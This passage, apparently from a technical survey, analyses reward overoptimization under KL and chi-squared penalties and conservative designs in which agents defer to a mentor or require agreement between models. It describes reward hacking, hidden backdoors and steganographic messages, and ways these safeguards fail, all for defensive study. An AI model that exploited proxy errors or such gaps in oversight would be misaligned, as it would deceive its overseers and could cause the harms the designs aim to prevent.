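More training data for the reward model moves the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a ceiling for a simple case in which the true values of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the KL budget is K nats, the average gain in true value is at most

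σ × √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the optimizer has no information about any others.

If p is 1%, 3,000 comparisons support a budget of about 4.1 nats and a gain of at most 2.9σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the budget is 8.7 nats and the maximum gain is 4.2σ. A hundred times as much data roughly doubles the useful budget but raises the maximum gain by less than half.

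Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 samples per answer. For their smallest trained reward model, a curve proportional to √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest true value reached, compared with 99.0% for a curve in ln M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The slow growth is therefore more certain than its exact shape.

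In their proof, exceeding the budget wastes effort but does no harm, because the score is the best possible estimate of true value given the comparisons. But a trained reward model can assign confident but wrong scores to answers unlike those in its training comparisons, and exceeding the budget then does harm.

### Rare errors that are very large

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as the sum of true value and an error, and proves that whether a KL penalty works depends on the error's tail. The penalty fails completely if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Very large errors are then rare, but not so rare that a policy needs a large KL divergence from the base policy to exploit them.

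A policy can copy the base policy except that, with a total probability of 10/t, it picks an option whose error is above t. This adds at least 10 to the average error, and so to the average score, whatever t is. The table lists this policy's divergence from the base policy, in nats, for three kinds of tail.

| Chance of an error above t under the base policy | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
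|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy) | 1.06 | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| e^−t (light) | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Bell curve (light) | 500 | 5,000 | 5 million |

When the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can get the same gain with less divergence by choosing a larger error less often. Kwa and colleagues show that some policy can reach any average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. Raising the penalty's weight doesn't help, because there is almost no divergence to penalize. If true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base cannot have a noticeably higher average true value, so the whole gain in score is error.

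That would be a failure but not a disaster, since the policy is just no better than its base. But the same arithmetic applies to harm. If the base policy causes harm greater than t with probability 1/t³, a policy within 0.0003 nats of it can add about 15 units of harm per decision on average. A KL limit therefore restricts the average loss only if very large losses are extremely rare under the base policy.

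When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty increases true value. Suppose true value and error follow independent normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1. Under a penalty with weight β, the best policy raises both averages by 1/β, so reducing β from 1 to 0.1 increases the gain in true value from 1 to 10. If the error's standard deviation is 2 instead, the score rises five times as much as true value, but true value still rises by 1/β. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for such errors in general, true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true value itself has no upper limit.

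### Which tail do real reward models have?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Each set of scores looked roughly like a bell curve, except Starling's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous.

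Sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling rated as highly as possible. The best one they found was so unlikely that a policy using it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama, for an average gain of only about 0.026 in score. Such a small gain for so much divergence is good evidence that rare, huge errors in this model are hard to exploit. It isn't proof, because there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a light-tailed score only suggests that its error is light-tailed too. Designers can remove the doubt about the score by capping it, but a cap can create new errors. For example, a trading system with capped rewards has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

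True value fell in Gao and colleagues' results, but it should have kept rising if the errors were light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors weren't independent, so that answers with large errors also tended to be worse.

Independence is a strong assumption, and some weaker assumptions that sound sufficient are not, such as the error averaging zero at every level of true value. In one of their examples that meets this condition, true value follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when true value lies between −1 and 1, and is always zero otherwise. An option can score 10 by having a true value of 10, which happens about once in 10^23 draws, or by having a true value between −1 and 1 and an error of 9 or more, which happens roughly once in a million. Nearly every option with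 a very high score therefore has a true value between −1 and 1, and optimizing harder cannot raise average true value much above 1.

### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from something designers can measure more easily than a tail. They require only that the score and true value have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. The two can differ by any amount elsewhere. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true value compatible with that correlation, which gives

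gain in true value ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

Here g is the gain in average score, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy.

The bound follows from splitting true value into two parts. One is r times the score, and it rises by r × g. The other is √(1 − r²) times a quantity uncorrelated with the score, so a rise in the score doesn't show whether that quantity rose or fell. An optimizer that raises the score by g must have a χ² of at least g². Any χ² beyond that may have come from lowering the uncorrelated quantity, by at most √(χ² − g²).

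With r = 0.8 and g = 1, a policy with χ² = 2 is sure to gain at least

0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × √(2 − 1) = 0.2.

With χ² = 5, the same gain in score guarantees only 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, so the policy may be worse than its base.

We can check the bound against the fertilizer example, where the true value is known. Among the farmer's past choices, the amount of fertilizer has a correlation of about 0.82 with true value. A KL penalty moves his whole bell curve to the right, and the bound guarantees an improvement for any move of up to 1.38 units. The average true value stays above its old level until the move reaches 2 units, so the guarantee is cautious here but still useful.

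A limit on chi-squared divergence also works in the heavy-tailed case where a limit on KL divergence failed. The policy with t = 1,000 has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, but its χ² is about 100,000, and at t = 1,000,000 it is about 100 million. In general, a policy can change the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times that quantity's standard deviation under the base policy. So a χ² limit requires the errors to have a finite standard deviation, whereas a KL limit requires them to have light tails.

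### Best-of-N under the same bound

If no two answers tie, best-of-N sampling has a χ² of (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. The next table shows the bound for scores that follow a bell curve.

| N | Gain in score | χ² | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.8 | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.3 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.3 | 0.19 | 1.04 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 31 | −1.17 | 0.64 |

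The guarantee rises and then falls as N grows, much as true value did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and a more accurate score moves the peak to a larger N. The guarantee falls because the score rises only slowly with N, while χ² grows in proportion to N. True value need not fall when the guarantee does. If true value and score jointly followed a bell curve with r = 0.8, the best of 64 answers would gain 0.8 × 2.34 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations of true value.

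Designers can also stop extra samples from adding ever more pressure. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) describe soft best-of-N, which draws N answers and picks one at random, favouring higher scores by a fixed factor. As N grows, the result approaches what a KL penalty of fixed weight would produce, rather than the single highest-scoring answer. They set the strength of that preference using a small number of answers whose true reward is known. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of best-of-N by Huang and co-authors among work on pessimistic adjustments that reduce overoptimization.

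### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments, including the glucose and tomato tasks. In a traffic simulator, a few automated cars drove among human drivers, and the score was average speed. Without a penalty, the automated cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic flowing while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In a pandemic simulator, the score omitted the political damage caused by restrictions. In the fifth environment, a language model answered prompts, a small reward model provided the score, and a larger one provided the true value.

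The table shows the median true value over five runs. Higher is better, including among negative numbers.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
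| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |

Every penalty prevented most of the damage. In the glucose task, nearly all the further improvement came from comparing the states reached as well as the actions. The choice between KL and χ² hardly mattered there, but it mattered a lot in the tomato task. For the language model, the advantage of χ² was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

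These figures overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by looking at true value, which designers usually cannot do. Their results still suggest that the χ² penalty is less sensitive to a poor choice of strength, since it worked well over a wider range.

Liu and colleagues set the strength without using true value. They trained agents in the same five environments to maximize the worst case in their bound, tried several values of r, and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values were 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for both tomatoes and the language model. Their agents did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' in the worst case, which is unsurprising because they were trained for it, and about as well in actual true value. Liu and colleagues chose r rather than measuring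 it, so the guarantee holds only if the real correlation is at least that high.

They also found that agents trained by Laidlaw and colleagues' method visited states that the base policy never visits. The base policy's behaviour provides no evidence about true value in those states, so no guarantee applies and the worst case is unlimited. An exact χ² would rule out such visits because it would be infinite for any agent that made them, but the network that estimates the divergence had too little training to recognize these states. Training it longer greatly reduced the visits. Liu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the average estimation error. Apart from a constant term, that limit falls with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the remainder takes 16 times as many samples, though the actual error may shrink faster. A learned base policy adds the opposite problem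 because it may give some probability to things that trusted people never do, which makes χ² finite where it ought to be infinite.

### Avoiding steep peaks instead of distance

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalize how sharply the average score changes when training slightly adjusts the language model, instead of penalizing distance from a base policy. They argue that similar answers should have similar true value, so if their scores differ sharply, one of the scores is probably wrong.

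They report that their method beat a KL penalty in several tasks, including general assistance judged by GPT and mathematics graded by another language model. In one run without their method, a small model was trained on school mathematics using scores from a slightly larger judge. The steepness of the score rose sharply just as true performance collapsed, so developers might use such a rise as a warning sign.

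The method should work against errors like the thin spike that Cross and colleagues added to a score, but it is less promising against errors that cover a wide area. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether it keeps a system out of flat regions where the score is wrong throughout. They also acknowledge that their proof assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens.

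### What designers would have to measure

Setting the correlation bound to zero gives a simple test. A policy is at least as good as its base if

χ² ≤ g² / (1 − r²).

For a gain in score of one standard deviation, this allows a χ² of 10.3 when r = 0.95, 2.8 when r = 0.8, and 1.1 when r = 0.3. Developers can compute g from the score. They can calculate χ² for a system that gives single answers, but have to estimate it for an agent that moves through many states.

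The correlation is hard to estimate. Designers can ask people to judge a random sample of the base policy's behaviour, but the sample may contain no disasters. Suppose the base policy's true value has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation r of 0.8 with the score, apart from a disaster that lowers true value by 10,000 and happens once in a million decisions. Someone who checks 10,000 decisions has a 99% chance of seeing no disaster, and would then estimate r at about 0.8. But the disaster raises the standard deviation of true value to about 10, which lowers the real correlation to about 0.08 if disasters don't affect the score. The largest safe χ² is then 1.006 instead of 2.8.

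A limit on average divergence gives weak protection against such a disaster, because an optimizer can use all the divergence it is allowed to make one rare event more likely. The table shows how likely a one-in-a-million disaster can become under three limits of similar overall size.

| Limit | Highest probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 1 in 10 |
| χ² of 2 | 1 in 700 |
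| Quantilizer with q = 1/3 | 1 in 330,000 |

The quantilizer also has a χ² of 2, but it cannot make any single action more than three times as likely. Keeping the probability of the disaster below 1 in 100,000 with a χ² limit of 2 would require a base policy that causes the disaster less than once in 20 billion decisions, a rate too low for anyone to confirm by observation.

A χ² threshold is therefore most reliable where losses have a known limit not far beyond the ordinary range. A few thousand checked decisions can then give a good estimate of r. The test above then gives the largest safe χ², as long as the comparison covers every state that affects true value and the agent stays out of states its base policy never visits. A system that drafts product descriptions for an editor to approve might meet these conditions. For a system that could cause a rare but enormous loss, designers need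 a separate limit on how likely that loss can become, because a good correlation in ordinary behaviour provides almost no evidence about such losses.

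## Pessimism, asking for help and agreement between models

A more direct way to limit rare, enormous losses is to build an agent that does not act alone when its models of safe behaviour disagree. The agent keeps several hypotheses about what a trusted person would do and acts alone only as far as all of them allow. Otherwise it asks that person or does nothing.

### The lowest of several probabilities

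Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that works this way. It watches a demonstrator, such as the pepper merchant, and gives more weight to hypotheses that predict her choices well. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
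2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose three hypotheses about the merchant remain after a period of watching her.

| | Weight | Buy | Sell | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: she buys half the time | 0.6 | 50% | 50% | |
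| B: she buys 60% of the time | 0.395 | 60% | 40% | |
| C: from now on she always buys | 0.005 | 100% | 0% | |
| Ordinary weighted average | | 54.2% | 45.8% | never |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.01 (keeps A and B) | | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.001 (keeps all three) | | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Hypothesis C resembles the programs that switch to maximizing the score after something new happens. An optimizer kept close to the weighted average can exploit hypothesis C. The average gives a season of 1,000 purchases a probability of at least 0.5%, so always buying uses at most ln 200 ≈ 5.3 nats. The pessimistic imitator never gives a purchase a probability above 50% while it keeps hypothesis A, so always buying for the same season uses at least 1,000 × ln 2 ≈ 693 nats relative to the imitator.

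Keeping C makes the imitator ask more often but never buy more often. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the method, presents it as a way to limit mesa-optimizers, learned programs that pursue their own goals. Such a program might predict the merchant perfectly until it had a chance to do harm. As long as the imitator also keeps a correct hypothesis, the program can only make it ask extra questions.

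The imitator updates its weights only when the demonstrator chooses. If it also learned from its own purchases, several in a row would look like evidence for C.

### What the imitator guarantees

The guarantees assume that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the hypotheses. If that policy starts with weight w, the probability that the imitator keeps it at every step is at least 1 − α/w. For example, if w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, the probability is at least 99%. While the imitator keeps the true policy, it cannot give any action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so it gives zero probability to anything she would never do.

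This covers only the imitator's own choices. Suppose hypothesis A is true and α = 0.01. The imitator buys 50% of the time and asks the merchant 10% of the time, and when asked, she buys half the time. Together they buy 55% of the time, compared with her usual 50%. Small shifts like this can add up over many steps, so Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove a bound on how likely a whole course of events can become.

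That bound is zero for anything the demonstrator would never bring about, but very weak for events that are merely rare. With two actions, 1,000 steps and the values of w and α above, it guarantees that an event's probability is below 1% only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event has about seven trillion zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

The imitator must also stop asking all the time, or it would be useless. Let θₜ be its probability of asking at step t. Then the expected value of

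θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …

is at most n × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12), where n is the number of actions. Since the sum is finite, asking becomes rare, though it need not end. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would keep asking forever.

In practice the imitator may ask for help far less often than the bound allows. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each client wants a particular mix of features, such as Michelin stars or vegetarian options, and quits after seeing strong evidence of a different mix. The imitator started with 531,441 hypotheses and α at 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a client request, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of 20 runs. If all the hypotheses started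 with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the actual sum cannot have averaged more than the number of times the imitator asked for help.

### Staying close to a cautious imitator

An agent that only imitates cannot make much use of a score, so Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose using the pessimistic imitator as the base policy for an agent that maximizes one. Their Theorem 4 shows that any agent within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator.

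The proof takes one line. The divergence from the imitator is

KL(agent‖imitator) = Σ agent(a) × ln( agent(a) / imitator(a) ).

If the imitator's probability for every action is no higher than the demonstrator's, replacing it with the demonstrator's can only lower each term. Therefore

KL(agent‖demonstrator) ≤ KL(agent‖imitator).

As long as the true hypothesis is in the kept set, no policy can be close to the pessimistic imitator but far from the demonstrator. An ordinary imitator does not guarantee this.

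However, the agent must be able to decline to act. With A and B in the kept set, the imitator's probabilities for buying and selling add up to 0.9. An agent that always buys or sells therefore diverges from the imitator by at least −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 nats per deal, or about 105 nats over 1,000 deals if the kept set never changes. A budget of 20 nats would exclude every such agent. Cohen and colleagues let the agent decline to choose, and suggest scoring any unfinished sequence as zero so that the agent acts whenever it can. Ideally, it would ask a person when it declines.

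Theorem 4 does not address the edge of the accepted region. An agent with a budget of 1 nat can still raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in ten, even if the budget is measured from the demonstrator herself. The theorem is also untested, because nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator at the scale of a modern language model.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

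*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had earlier applied pessimism to an agent that plans. This agent's hypotheses are world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that will follow its actions. The agent selects world-models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until they cover a share β of the total weight. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of them. It always hands the choice to a mentor if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, and it may also do so if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

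The main safety result concerns an event E that has never happened, such as one trader cornering the pepper market. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own choice is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the true world-model's starting weight and c depends on how hard E is to describe. The proof gives the true world-model a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can separate the two before E, so the twin keeps a fixed share c of the true model's weight. If β is close enough to 1, the agent has to include the twin, and any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

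Twins like this one were the ordinary imitator's weakness, but here they give the agent a reason to avoid the event. Nobody has to describe the event in advance or recognize it when it happens.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w and c are each one in a million, reducing the risk to 1% requires β to be within 10⁻¹⁴ of 1. An agent that pessimistic is equally wary of harmless new events that are as easy to describe as E, so it would not perform the first heart transplant itself, and a mentor would have to do it.

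Even so, the agent can outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, while its probability of asking for help goes to zero. In one example, a mentor flips a fair coin at each step, and heads earns twice the reward of tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

That example also shows that the safety result does not count a disaster that the agent sets up and the mentor completes. Let E be the moment when an outside observer becomes 99% sure that the coin is biased. A fair coin would probably never produce E, but Cohen and Hutter show that the agent's behaviour is certain to produce it eventually. Since a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause E itself, the mentor must usually make the final flip. Similarly, an agent might buy pepper until one more sack would corner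 the market and then defer to the merchant, who buys another sack half the time.

The method for choosing which hypotheses to keep can also support a separate outcome-level check. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses it to bound the probability that an action does harm. If the true hypothesis is in the kept set, the real probability of harm cannot exceed the maximum given by any kept hypothesis. A checker could block an action whenever that maximum is too large.

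### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Weighing every plausible hypothesis takes too much computation for most real problems. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use similarity between situations instead. Their agent faces a long series of situations, and each choice carries some risk of irreversible catastrophe. The agent never observes that risk, but it can ask a mentor what to do.

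They assume that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a different situation, the risk rises by at most L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.5 and the distance is 0.1, copying adds at most 5 percentage points to the risk.

This assumption is not enough. Their Theorem 4.1 shows that, in the worst case, an agent whose questions become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and makes the safe action in each one independent of the others, so an agent that seldom asks has to guess in most sections.

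Theorem 5.2 gives a more hopeful result, but it also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent keeps updating a guess at the mentor's policy. It follows that guess unless the situation is too far from every one in which it has seen the mentor take the proposed action, in which case it asks the mentor for help. Over T steps, the added risk of catastrophe shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of requests for help grows roughly like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation.

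Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee gives an added risk of 1% and questions at 10% of steps with one feature. With ten features, the added risk is 52% and the agent asks questions at 72% of steps. Halving that 52% would take about two million times as many steps. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use when describing a situation takes many features, though an actual agent may do better than its guarantee.

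*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and its rate of asking for help goes to zero, even if some mistakes are permanent and the agent never sees the same state twice. As before, the experience it needs grows exponentially with the number of features.

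The rule for when to ask for help is a typicality test, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that a detector of unfamiliar inputs could measure the distance from familiar situations. For some classes of policy, their guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, so a determined search does not defeat it. But the distance has to reflect differences in danger. For example, a measure that counts chemical features would put the poison fluoroacetic acid close to the acid in vinegar.

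### Agreement between separately built models

Agreement can also protect against a model built or altered to do harm. A model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking image or a vulnerability in a long program, and in some cases no inspection of the output can reveal it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead compares how likely several models were to produce the output.

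Suppose there are k models, and at least s of them are safe, but nobody knows which. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities).

If three models each give an answer a probability of 1%, the algorithm always accepts it. If one model always gives a certain answer and the other two give it one time in a million, then with s = 2 the algorithm accepts it about 3 times in a million. The algorithm tries up to R answers and abstains if it accepts none.

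Theorem 5.2 of that paper shows that, under any definition of "unsafe", the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. Kalai and colleagues also show that the other models can at most choose one of R answers drawn from the safe models or force the algorithm to abstain. Their influence is therefore like that of best-of-R sampling, and the bound has the same form as that of a quantilizer with q = 1/R.

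How often the algorithm abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives that answer. If one merchant buys 50% of the time and another buys 60% of the time, their overlap is 0.9 for one deal but only about 0.0014 for a sequence of 1,000 deals. The table gives the guarantees for three models, two of which are safe, with an average risk of one in a million.

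| R | Highest risk of an unsafe output | Most it can abstain, overlap 0.2 | Most it can abstain, overlap 0.0014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 35% | 99.3% |
| 50 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0% | 50% |

Long texts from separately trained language models may overlap even less. The method is better suited to short, tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that abstains less often. After R failures, it has a 50% chance of returning one of the rejected answers that came closest to passing the agreement test.

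Kalai and colleagues tested their algorithm on 30 image prompts, with two ordinary sources and a third that hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. The algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third gave its own image a probability of 1. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%.

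Separately built models may still share a weakness. The guarantee covers a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave on a secret prompt, unless somebody plants it in more than k − s models. But prompts that bypass one language model's safety training often work on others too. If all the models respond to such a prompt in the same harmful way, the algorithm has no disagreement to detect.

### When the true hypothesis is missing

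The pessimistic imitator has the same problem if every hypothesis it keeps is wrong in the same way. Suppose the merchant would never hold more than 150 extra sacks, but in the records her stock never came near that level. Every hypothesis predicts that she buys half the time, regardless of her stock. They still agree at 150 sacks, so the imitator keeps buying without asking for help. An agent kept close to the imitator can corner the market with a divergence of about 20 nats from it, though the agent's divergence from the merchant is infinite. The relocation claim predicts this kind of false accept, which here comes from a gap in the set of hypotheses.

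Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that a computer model of a human demonstrator will always differ somewhat from the person. They think the imitator would plausibly still be safe if the best available model of the demonstrator rarely causes disasters, but they have not proved this.

A set of hypotheses is nevertheless easier to make safe than a single typicality model. A dangerous action is blocked if any hypothesis in the kept set gives it a low enough probability, however wrong the others are. Designers who are unsure whether to include a hypothesis can keep it, though the system will then ask more questions. They have no such choice with a single model, because its mistakes can let harmful actions through as easily as they exclude good ones.

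The exact methods consider so many hypotheses that no practical computer could run them. An ensemble of trained networks is the obvious substitute, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that it covers every relevant kind of hypothesis. Five networks drawn at random in proportion to the hypotheses' weights would have a 59% chance of missing a hypothesis with 10% of the weight. Real ensembles may do worse because their members tend to share errors.

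Asking for help also requires somebody who can answer in time. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 140 metres in the five seconds that a distracted passenger might need to take over. Refusing to act is no safer in that case, because the car keeps moving when its software stops steering. Asking works better for a trading agent, which can usually wait a few minutes for the merchant to reply.

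Designers will notice frequent questions much sooner than a missing hypothesis. In the merchant's case, raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 drops hypothesis C, which cuts the questions from half of all deals to a tenth. If C is wrong, as it almost certainly is, this saves the merchant a great deal of time and does no harm. But the same change would also drop a true hypothesis with equally little weight, and at first the merchant would notice only that the agent was easier to use.
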